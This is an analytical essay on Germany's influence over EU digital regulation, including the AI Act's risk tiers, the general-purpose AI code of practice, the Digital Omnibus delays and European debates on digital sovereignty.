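Barker and Hagebölling consider Germany perhaps the most important force behind the EU's digital rules. Germany often legislates early, and the Commission follows the German debate because a proposal that Germany already likes will pass more easily. Germany adopted an IT security law in 2015, a year before the EU's directive on network security, and a law on illegal content on social media in 2017, three years before the Commission proposed the Digital Services Act. Germans also hold many of the posts in which the EU turns proposals into law, and only France places its people as effectively. For example, German members of the European Parliament steered the GDPR and the Digital Markets Act through the chamber.

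EU rules also influence legislation abroad. Barker and Hagebölling name Argentina, South Korea, Japan, Kenya and California among the places that have drawn on the GDPR. Germany also has international influence through technical standards, where its companies and institutes matter more than its government. It ran 18 percent of the committee secretariats at the International Organization for Standardization and supplied 29 percent of the working-group chairs at the International Electrotechnical Commission. But its relative influence was declining as Chinese companies took over important working groups.

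Early German laws do not always prevail. Germany's social media law conflicted with the Digital Services Act. Even when a German law comes first, that doesn't prove it inspired the EU law, since several governments were working on the same problems. The AI Act is a good test of the claim. Barker and Hagebölling say that Germany's Data Ethics Commission, an expert body appointed by the federal government, outlined risk categories for AI in 2017, and that the European Commission's 2020 White Paper and 2021 draft Act reflected them.

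The date is wrong, because the Data Ethics Commission (2019) issued its opinion on 23 October 2019. The commission did not exist in 2017. The government set it up on 18 July 2018, according to *Report of the Data Ethics Commission strengthens Data Protection* (2019), a press release from Germany's federal data protection commissioner (BfDI). The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) appeared on 19 February 2020. Germany was therefore about four months ahead, not two or three years as the report implies, and officials in Brussels may well have been drafting the white paper by October 2019.

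The German Data Ethics Commission still came first, and its scheme resembles the later law. The law firm Clifford Chance's *Report by the German Data Ethics Commission on data handling* (2019) describes the five-tier "criticality pyramid" the commission proposed. Systems with little or no potential for harm needed no special rules, conditions became stricter as the potential harm grew, and the worst systems faced a full or partial ban. The draft AI Act had four risk levels, which Grozdanovski and De Cooman's *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights!* lists as non-high, limited, high and unacceptable. The German scheme was broader in one respect, since it covered algorithmic systems in general, including AI.

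The German opinion was probably an important influence on the Act, but the evidence does not show that it was the origin. The day after the opinion came out, *A.I. Regulation Is Coming Soon. Here's What the Future May Hold* (Meyer, 2019) advised *Fortune* readers to look to Berlin for the future of global AI rules. Within two weeks, Germany's federation of consumer organisations, vzbv, turned the opinion into demands on EU legislators in *Recommendations of the Data Ethics Commission* (2019). But pressure also came from outside Germany. The EU's own data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2020), responded to the White Paper by asking for a "more robust and nuanced risk classification scheme". This suggests that the White Paper had not adopted the five German tiers, and that the finer grading in the draft Act had more than one source.

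The same opinion called for a human-centred "European way" in the race for new technologies. Barker and Hagebölling wanted Germany to drop this kind of language, yet they trace one of Europe's main exports to the body that used it.

### Where European influence runs out

Barker and Hagebölling repeat Barker's warning about the EU's falling share of the world economy, but offer no more evidence than he did that companies were abandoning European rules. They add that growing demand in India and the developing world will give those markets more influence over global rules.

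Enforcement is a newer concern. Germany's 17 data protection authorities concentrated on American companies, which was understandable when those companies dominated the market. Barker and Hagebölling argue that the authorities paid too little attention to violations by European, British, Canadian and Japanese companies, and above all by Chinese and Russian ones. They suggest that the authorities are cautious towards China partly because German companies sell a great deal there and fear retaliation. If foreigners conclude that European law exists to restrain American business, they have less reason to treat it as a neutral model. The criticism would be more persuasive if Barker and Hagebölling compared the number of cases against each country's companies with that country's share of the market, but they supply neither figure.

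In 2021 China adopted a statute, modelled on an EU law, that blocks the effect of foreign sanctions on its territory. Its rules on personal data, competition and algorithms also borrow from European debates, and occasionally from the text of European laws. Barker and Hagebölling see these laws as tools for bringing Chinese technology companies under the Communist Party's control. Counting similar statutes to measure the de jure Brussels effect would make China look like a success, but the wording of a data protection law matters less than whether an independent court or regulator can enforce it against the state.

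### Model clauses, impact assessments and expiry dates

Barker and Hagebölling propose model clauses that friendly governments could insert into their own laws to adopt European rules. A public repository would hold modules on data transfers, content moderation and the security of connected devices. A country that used the data module could more quickly obtain the EU's recognition that it protects personal data adequately. Barker and Hagebölling want the clauses worded to rule out mass surveillance and censorship. That would help a well-meaning government that lacks specialist lawyers, but an authoritarian government could still copy the module and delete the safeguard.

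Geopolitical impact assessments are meant to address that danger. Before adopting a law, German and EU officials would ask how it might encourage censorship, weaker cybersecurity or a fragmented internet in other countries. An obvious candidate is the Commission's 2022 proposal on child sexual abuse material, which could lead messaging services to scan private messages on users' phones. Officials would ask what a dictatorship might search for with the same software. Weighing that risk against the protection of children in Europe would still be a political choice.

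Barker and Hagebölling also wanted the foreign and defence ministries more closely involved, partly for fear that the AI Act would keep useful technology from European armed forces. The final Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, so the remaining difficulty is mostly with products that also have civilian customers.

Their last remedy, review and sunset clauses, addresses Barker's old complaint that law lags behind technology. A review clause obliges officials to check at set times whether a law still works, and under a sunset clause the law expires unless legislators renew it. Both would make it easier to correct mistakes, but a sunset clause could weaken the Brussels effect. A company is less likely to redesign its products worldwide for a rule that may lapse in five years, and a foreign parliament has less reason to copy it. Reviews carry less of this risk, and the final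 AI Act provides for them without setting an expiry date.

### Advice for three world orders

In July 2023 a DGAP working group on the *Zeitenwende*, Germany's word for the turning point in its security policy after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, published the brief *Decisive but Forgotten*. In it, Fägersten and Rühlig (2023) argued that the German debate about this turning point had almost ignored digital technology. Fägersten worked at the Swedish Institute of International Affairs and Rühlig at DGAP.

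Fägersten and Rühlig divide Europe's aim of "strategic autonomy", which they treat as close to digital sovereignty, into four goals: resilient supply chains, national security, the protection of values, and competitiveness. These goals can require different measures. For example, a company that wants resilience should buy from several countries, while a government worried about espionage may want to exclude some of those suppliers. Fägersten and Rühlig therefore think no single policy can deliver autonomy, and governments should judge each technology separately.

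The right policy also depends on what kind of world Europe expects. Fägersten and Rühlig describe three simplified distributions of power and develop a strategy for each, whereas the 2021 scenarios were stories about the year 2030.

| World order | Europe's aim | Main measures | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-polar: no power can keep order | Self-reliance in essential goods | Stronger defence, strict export controls, state-led industry | Very heavy state intervention, or too narrow a list of essentials |
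| Bipolar: Europe sides with the United States against China | Independence from rivals, above all China | Buying from allies, joint limits on exports | Europe follows American decisions and loses trade with China |
| Multipolar: Europe is a power in its own right | Making technology that others cannot do without | Industrial policy, varied suppliers, European vendors for security | Europe may fail and weaken its alliance in the attempt |

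In the bipolar world, a German ministry that needs a cloud provider can choose an American company and should avoid a Chinese one. In the multipolar world, it has reason to choose a European company for sensitive work, even at a higher price. In the zero-polar world, it needs a service that would keep running if every foreign supplier failed. Barker and Hagebölling's advice fits the bipolar world best, while France's position on cloud certification makes more sense in the other two. The dispute over what sovereignty means is therefore partly about how far Europe can rely on the United States.

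Fägersten and Rühlig do not say which world is most likely, and they expect a sensible policy to mix the three. They mention the possibility of a second Trump presidency, which Barker and Hagebölling did not, and see lower exposure to American politics as an advantage of the multipolar strategy. But they doubt that Europe has the technological strength to carry it out.

Some measures would help in any of the three worlds. Europe needs a more unified market for technology and its financing because, in Fägersten and Rühlig's view, its companies innovate well enough but lack the money to grow, and their inventions end up abroad, mostly in the United States. Governments also need more people who understand the technology. The US law subsidising chip production reserves 2 percent of its money for building the state's own expertise, and they estimate that even 0.1 percent of European technology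 spending would multiply what agencies now have.

Spreading European rules plays only a small part in these strategies. In the zero-polar world, defending values hardly matters, and in the multipolar one, Europe protects its values at home and accepts that it cannot spread them. Values count for more in the bipolar world, but Europe promotes them as a member of an American-led alliance. In Bradford's account, the EU could set global standards without negotiating with anyone, whereas Fägersten and Rühlig think it must act together with like-minded countries to get others to adopt technology that respects its values.

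## 2024–2026: general-purpose AI, European developers and influence abroad

In November 2023, Germany, France and Italy opposed the European Parliament's plan to put binding duties for foundation models in the AI Act, preferring codes of conduct. Foundation models are the large models behind chatbots, which the final Act calls general-purpose AI models. The German AI Association (2023) backed the three governments and asked legislators to keep to the Commission's original plan for a technology-neutral law on product safety. Legislators rejected this advice in December and kept separate duties for the models. Germany and France each had a national developer to consider, Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg and Mistral in Paris. Their shared position showed little of the contrast Barker and Hagebölling had drawn between Germany as the defender of open markets and France as the protector of European suppliers.

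DGAP's researchers appear to have written little about this dispute, the later code of practice for general-purpose models or the Digital Omnibus on AI. The closest text is Katja Muñoz's memo *Das KI-Momentum ergreifen* ("Seizing the AI Momentum"), published in March 2025, after Germany's federal election (DGAP, 2025). Muñoz, a research fellow at DGAP, thought Germany had an unusual opportunity because the Chinese start-up DeepSeek had matched established American models with a fraction of the usual computing power, and Donald Trump's immigration policy might drive researchers out of the United States. She also expected the AI Act to attract talent from abroad, but offered no evidence that researchers choose a country for its AI law. The OECD study she cited found that Germany was slipping in the competition for skilled workers, which the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, attributed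 partly to visa hurdles and slow digitalisation.

Muñoz wanted the Act to encourage trustworthy AI rather than slow it with bureaucracy. She asked for uniform application across the member states, clear deadlines, efficient certification and fewer hurdles for small firms. But much of the memo is about infrastructure. Even a European model as efficient as DeepSeek's would need computing power and cloud services that American companies almost entirely control, and Mistral had already turned to Microsoft to reach more users. She advised Germany to make itself indispensable in a few fields, as the Netherlands has done through ASML, which makes chipmaking machines. Her suggestions included energy-efficient chips and AI for precision manufacturing.

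### Two conditions for lasting influence

*The “European Way”* (Muñoz and Zenner 2025), an article for IPQ, made the broader argument about rules and power. Kai Zenner works outside DGAP, running the office of Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, and advising him on digital policy.

They argue that the EU fell back on regulation because it had no vision of what it wanted to achieve with digital technology. They count more than 100 legislative initiatives since 2010, although one of their three examples, the E-Commerce Directive, dates from 2000. They say the Brussels effect can last only if Europe has an attractive market and technological sovereignty, and that it currently has neither.

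Their figures are meant to show how far Europe has fallen behind. Between 2013 and 2023, Europe's share of the world market in information and communication technology dropped from 22 to 18 percent, while the American share rose to 38 percent and China's stayed at 11. Only five of the 50 largest technology companies are European, compared with 31 American and nine Chinese ones. Muñoz and Zenner do not say whether the market shares measure purchases by Europeans or sales by European companies. If they measure sales, they are evidence of weak industry but provide little evidence about the Brussels effect, which depends on what foreign companies can earn from European customers.

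The claim that Europe lacks an attractive market is also hard to reconcile with *The European Way*, an earlier policy paper that the same two people wrote with several others (Zenner and Muñoz, 2025). It listed a "vast internal market" first among Europe's existing advantages. The two statements are consistent only if "attractive" means easy for a start-up to grow in. As Muñoz's memo explains well, a European technology company has to cope with 27 regulatory environments, several languages and fragmented financing. A large American company can afford to deal with all of this, so the market may be very valuable to Google even if it is unattractive to a European founder.

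### Do foreign developers follow the Act?

The code of practice offers an early test of the EU's influence abroad. The Commission published it in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their duties on transparency, copyright and safety. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed it. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Most of the leading American developers were therefore still willing to do some compliance work for access to the European market, even though Europe had few models to replace theirs.

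A developer that signs the code may apply only some of it outside Europe. Training a large model is so expensive that developers are unlikely to train a separate one for the EU, so safety tests and copyright policies adopted for the EU may also benefit users elsewhere. But developers need not share the documents they send to the AI Office with anyone else. It is even easier for them to keep a model out of Europe while offering it elsewhere. In 2024 Meta withheld the licence for its multimodal Llama models, which process images as well as text, from people and companies based in the EU. It blamed unpredictable European regulation, though its main worry was reportedly data protection law and not the AI Act.

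References to the Act in company documents are weaker evidence still. A company may mention the Act in its annual report only to warn shareholders about fines, or cite the code in its safety policy without carrying out any of the tests the code describes. To establish compliance, a regulator has to check that the company did the required work adequately. Several developers also had safety policies before the Act took effect, and California has since passed its own law on the most advanced models, so a policy that satisfies both laws is not necessarily a result of the Brussels effect.

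The Commission could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models in their first year. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that on 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand access to the most advanced models, and that the unit evaluating them had 36 staff. That is a small team for checking several of the world's richest companies, and regulatory capacity is one of Bradford's five conditions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by October the Commission was facing criticism within the EU over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

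Among governments, South Korea has come closest to the European model. Its AI law, adopted in December 2024 and in effect since January 2026, sets extra duties for "high-impact" uses, a category much like the EU's high-risk one. Korean legislators could draw on the European text, but their law is far milder. It bans no uses outright and caps fines at 30 million won, less than €20,000.

The EU is also trying to persuade other governments directly. According to Uuk's newsletter, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, promised to keep seeking an international agreement on AI security despite American resistance. The EU backed a proposal by Finland, Norway and 20 other countries for an international body to monitor AI safety. Such agreements are unnecessary under Bradford's theory, so the renewed diplomacy suggests the Commission does not expect the market alone to spread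 rules on the dangers of the most advanced models.

### Who bears the cost of compliance?

Muñoz and Zenner write that excessive compliance requirements are causing start-ups and other small companies to fail, while the technology giants enlarge their legal departments and keep growing. They argue that Europe came to depend more on other people's innovations as it regulated more. They name no company that failed for this reason and give no cost figures.

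The AI Act could have caused only a little of any such damage by November 2025, because most of its high-risk duties did not yet apply. Its bans had applied since February and its rules for general-purpose models since August. A start-up selling software to rank job applicants might already have been paying lawyers to prepare, and uncertainty could have put off its investors, but the company did not yet have to complete a conformity assessment.

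The Digital Omnibus on AI then postponed the deadline. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, the day IPQ published the article, partly because the technical standards companies were supposed to follow were late. Parliament and the member states adopted the law in 2026.

| Duties | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Original bans, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
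| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Omnibus also extended some of the relief for small firms to somewhat larger firms and banned AI tools for making sexual images of people without their consent. Developers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to mark AI-generated content in a form that machines can detect.

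The delay gives small developers more time but leaves the high-risk duties largely in place. It also weakens the Act's influence abroad, at least for a while, because a foreign company has little reason to redesign its hiring software worldwide for a rule that does not yet bind it in Europe. South Korea's law, which appears to follow the EU's, took effect almost two years before the EU's duties for comparable uses.

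The policy brief *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), based on a focus group and interviews with people who work under these rules, points to a different problem from the one Muñoz and Zenner emphasise. It recommends simplifying the law without deregulating, by clarifying the rules, closing loopholes and separating overlapping laws sector by sector so that companies do not face "double regulation". The maker of an AI system that reads X-rays, for example, has to follow EU medical device law as well as the AI Act, and data protection law when it handles patient records. A single procedure that satisfied all three laws would help this company more than repealing one duty in the AI Act.

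The interviewees also repeatedly raised the rules on human oversight. The longer study, the Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, covers further difficulties, including the complexity of technical standards and the duties of companies that fine-tune someone else's model. Interviews like these are a good way to find where laws conflict, but they cannot measure how many start-ups have failed because of regulation. People who build AI also have an interest in lighter rules.

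Data protection may already have done more harm to European AI than the AI Act. The Decoder's *Germany and Europe's AI sector has strong research but few models* cites a German expert commission, which reported that many experts considered limited data the biggest obstacle for AI in Europe, ahead of limited computing power. In some cases, legal worries about the GDPR delayed German research models by several months and led to licences that ruled out commercial use. Barker lacked this kind of evidence in 2021, when he blamed the GDPR for holding back European AI. It supports a narrower claim than his, since a delay of a few months cannot explain the gap between European and American developers.

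### What the "European Way" would change

The policy paper came out through the TUM Think Tank in Munich on 12 May 2025, and DGAP lists it as an external publication. It is addressed to the EU institutions and the new German government, and warns against Europe remaining a "digital colony". In IPQ, Muñoz and Zenner name its six principles:

- governance based on principles,
- strategic resilience,
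- interoperability,
- sustainability,
- trust,
- a decentralised economic system.

Few European politicians would object to any of these, and the article does not say which should give way when they conflict. Interoperability, for instance, makes it easier for customers to leave American cloud providers, but also to leave European ones for American ones.

Muñoz and Zenner argue that Europe should try to lead where standards, economic leverage and resilience coincide, for example in basic AI models, cloud infrastructure, digital identity and quantum computing. For consumer platforms, they suggest that trustworthy foreign partners and interoperability rules may be enough. They criticise the Commission's international digital strategy of June 2025 for treating almost every technology as equally important. Their own list is shorter, but it still includes AI models and cloud computing, two of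 the most expensive fields in which to catch up.

Their historical model is Airbus, which France and Germany founded in 1970 to compete with Boeing. Airbus shows that European governments can build a world leader by pooling their resources, but it did not deliver more aircraft than Boeing until 2003. AI models become outdated within months, so governments would have to keep paying for new ones long before they knew whether the project would succeed. Gaia-X, the Franco-German cloud project, is a less encouraging precedent. In a March 2025 memo, Muñoz wanted the EU to develop it further, but by November she and Zenner were calling it "economically inconsequential".

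Muñoz and Zenner propose using Article 20 of the Treaty on European Union to get around disagreement among the 27 governments. The article allows at least nine member states to adopt common rules through the EU's institutions when the Union as a whole cannot agree within a reasonable time. Twenty-five states used it in 2012 to create a unitary patent. Under their proposal, willing states would choose priorities in AI, cloud and quantum computing and invest in them together, as European governments already do in microelectronics. Other states could join later, as with the Schengen area and the euro.

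DGAP presents Article 20 as a way around the unanimity requirement that often paralyses the EU, but digital laws do not usually require unanimity. The EU adopted the AI Act by qualified majority, so no single government could have vetoed it. Article 20 would be more useful for matters such as taxation, where each government does have a veto. It could also fragment the single market. If nine states had their own rules for cloud services, a start-up would face another legal boundary inside the EU, a problem DGAP has criticised since 2020. Joint investment avoids this problem. For a common European company law, the German expert commission similarly preferred an EU regulation that would apply directly in every member state, and suggested a "coalition of the willing" or a Franco-German initiative only as a fallback.

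### A second Brussels effect

Muñoz and Zenner hope for a second Brussels effect, in which Europe exports trustworthy technology, open protocols and human-centred standards instead of relying on regulation. The EU would list trusted partners, including Canada, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, India and Ukraine, and negotiate trade agreements with chapters on data protection and interoperability. They call this a third option beside American and Chinese technology. In 2022, Barker and Hagebölling had rejected a "third way" and put the United States at the centre of their alliance. Muñoz and Zenner do not name the United States among the partners.

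To spread its values through technology, Europe would have to make products that ministries in Brazil or India prefer to American and Chinese ones. This is quite different from the effect Bradford described, which does not require the EU to sell anything.

Muñoz and Zenner see demand for such products in India's Aadhaar identity system, Brazil's Pix payment system and Ukraine's Diia app for public services. All three are examples of governments wanting digital services that private platforms do not control, but none is a European export. India began issuing Aadhaar numbers in 2010, long before the GDPR, and its database of fingerprints and iris scans has alarmed privacy advocates. Countries that can build their own systems may want to cooperate with Europe as equals or compete with it.

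Two DGAP researchers have since studied what Europe and its rivals export. Weber (2026), in *The Geopolitics of AI App Exports*, used data on mobile downloads and found that the United States still dominated, China was growing rapidly and Europe was comparatively weak. Download data don't cover the AI in business software and machines, where Europe may do better. Valentin Weber recommends concentrating on embodied AI, which controls robots and other physical equipment. Barker similarly called for public funding for robotics and industrial machinery in 2021.

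In *Marginalizing Europe*, a DGAP policy brief, Weber and Laha (2026) warn that China is producing its own computing hardware and exporting AI technology, especially to Southeast Asia, from which Chinese manufacturers ship goods to other regions. They want Europe to bring these markets into its own supply chain. None of the partners Muñoz and Zenner name is in Southeast Asia.

### Sovereignty or managed dependence

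Philipp Staab, a professor at Humboldt University in Berlin, doubts that European governments are still pursuing sovereignty. His article "Technologischer Imperialismus" ("Technological Imperialism") appeared in 2025 in the same special issue of *Internationale Politik* as the German version of Muñoz and Zenner's article. *The battle for digital sovereignty*, a report by the news site German Foreign Policy, quotes Staab's article at length in English.

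Staab argues that Germany and the EU have "resigned themselves to a post-sovereign position". They spread their dependence across more suppliers and reduce it where they can, but they no longer expect to end it. Instead, they try to keep as much freedom of action as possible while building up Europe's own resources. He attributes this partly to trade, because German carmakers need access to the American market and Berlin has therefore avoided aggressive measures against American technology companies. The same constraint may make the EU hesitate to enforce its own rules strictly. Muñoz and Zenner's remedy, building more technology, would not remove that danger for many years.

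Staab mostly describes what governments do, while Muñoz and Zenner say what governments should do and accept that Europe cannot close every gap, so their disagreement is smaller than it looks. It mainly concerns AI models, chips and cloud services. Muñoz and Zenner think a country without its own capacity in these areas stays dependent however many partnerships it signs, whereas the policy Staab describes would count a second or third foreign supplier as progress.

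Hans-Jürgen Jakobs, a senior editor at the newspaper *Handelsblatt*, was more hopeful in another special issue of *Internationale Politik*. He warned that an American embargo could force European companies and authorities to shut down, but considered the AI race more open than the publicity around ChatGPT suggested. He cited a handful of companies as evidence, including Mistral and Helsing, a military AI maker and DGAP donor. These examples show that Europeans can still found ambitious AI companies, but they don't establish that European hospitals and ministries could do without American software.

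The EU's score on the University of Bonn's index of digital dependence barely moved between 2010 and 2023, despite a decade of speeches about sovereignty. This fits Staab's description better than Jakobs's optimism. The index covers hardware, platforms and patents, according to Mayer and Lu's *Global structures of digital dependence and the rise of technopoles* (2025). Such an overall score can miss the change Staab describes, because a country that replaces one foreign supplier with three may be just as dependent but harder to blackmail. According to taz's *Europas digitale Abhängigkeit wächst* (2026), Europe can hardly do without foreign providers for platforms such as operating systems, search engines and cloud services.

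*Internationale Politik* returned to the subject in October 2026 with three articles on private companies that control functions vital to states. In the article on health, part of *Macht ohne Mandat* (2026), Jana Ehrhardt-Joswig quotes Henrik Matthies, co-founder of a health data platform, as saying that Europeans have long been unable to act independently of American platforms. Surjo Soekadar, a brain researcher at Berlin's Charité hospital, told her that he avoids implants partly because patients could become dependent on a single provider and its business model.

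Dependence on China is growing too. Weber's *China's AI sweeps into Europe*, which DGAP featured in October 2026, describes how Chinese models are rapidly gaining ground in Europe and raises concerns about data security and digital sovereignty. Many of these models have public weights, so a German company can run one on its own servers, and Beijing cannot switch it off. This is less risky than relying on a foreign cloud service, though the company still depends on China for the next version. Releasing the weights also weakens the EU's leverage over the developer, because a firm that gives its model away may earn very little in Europe and so have less to lose by ignoring European rules.
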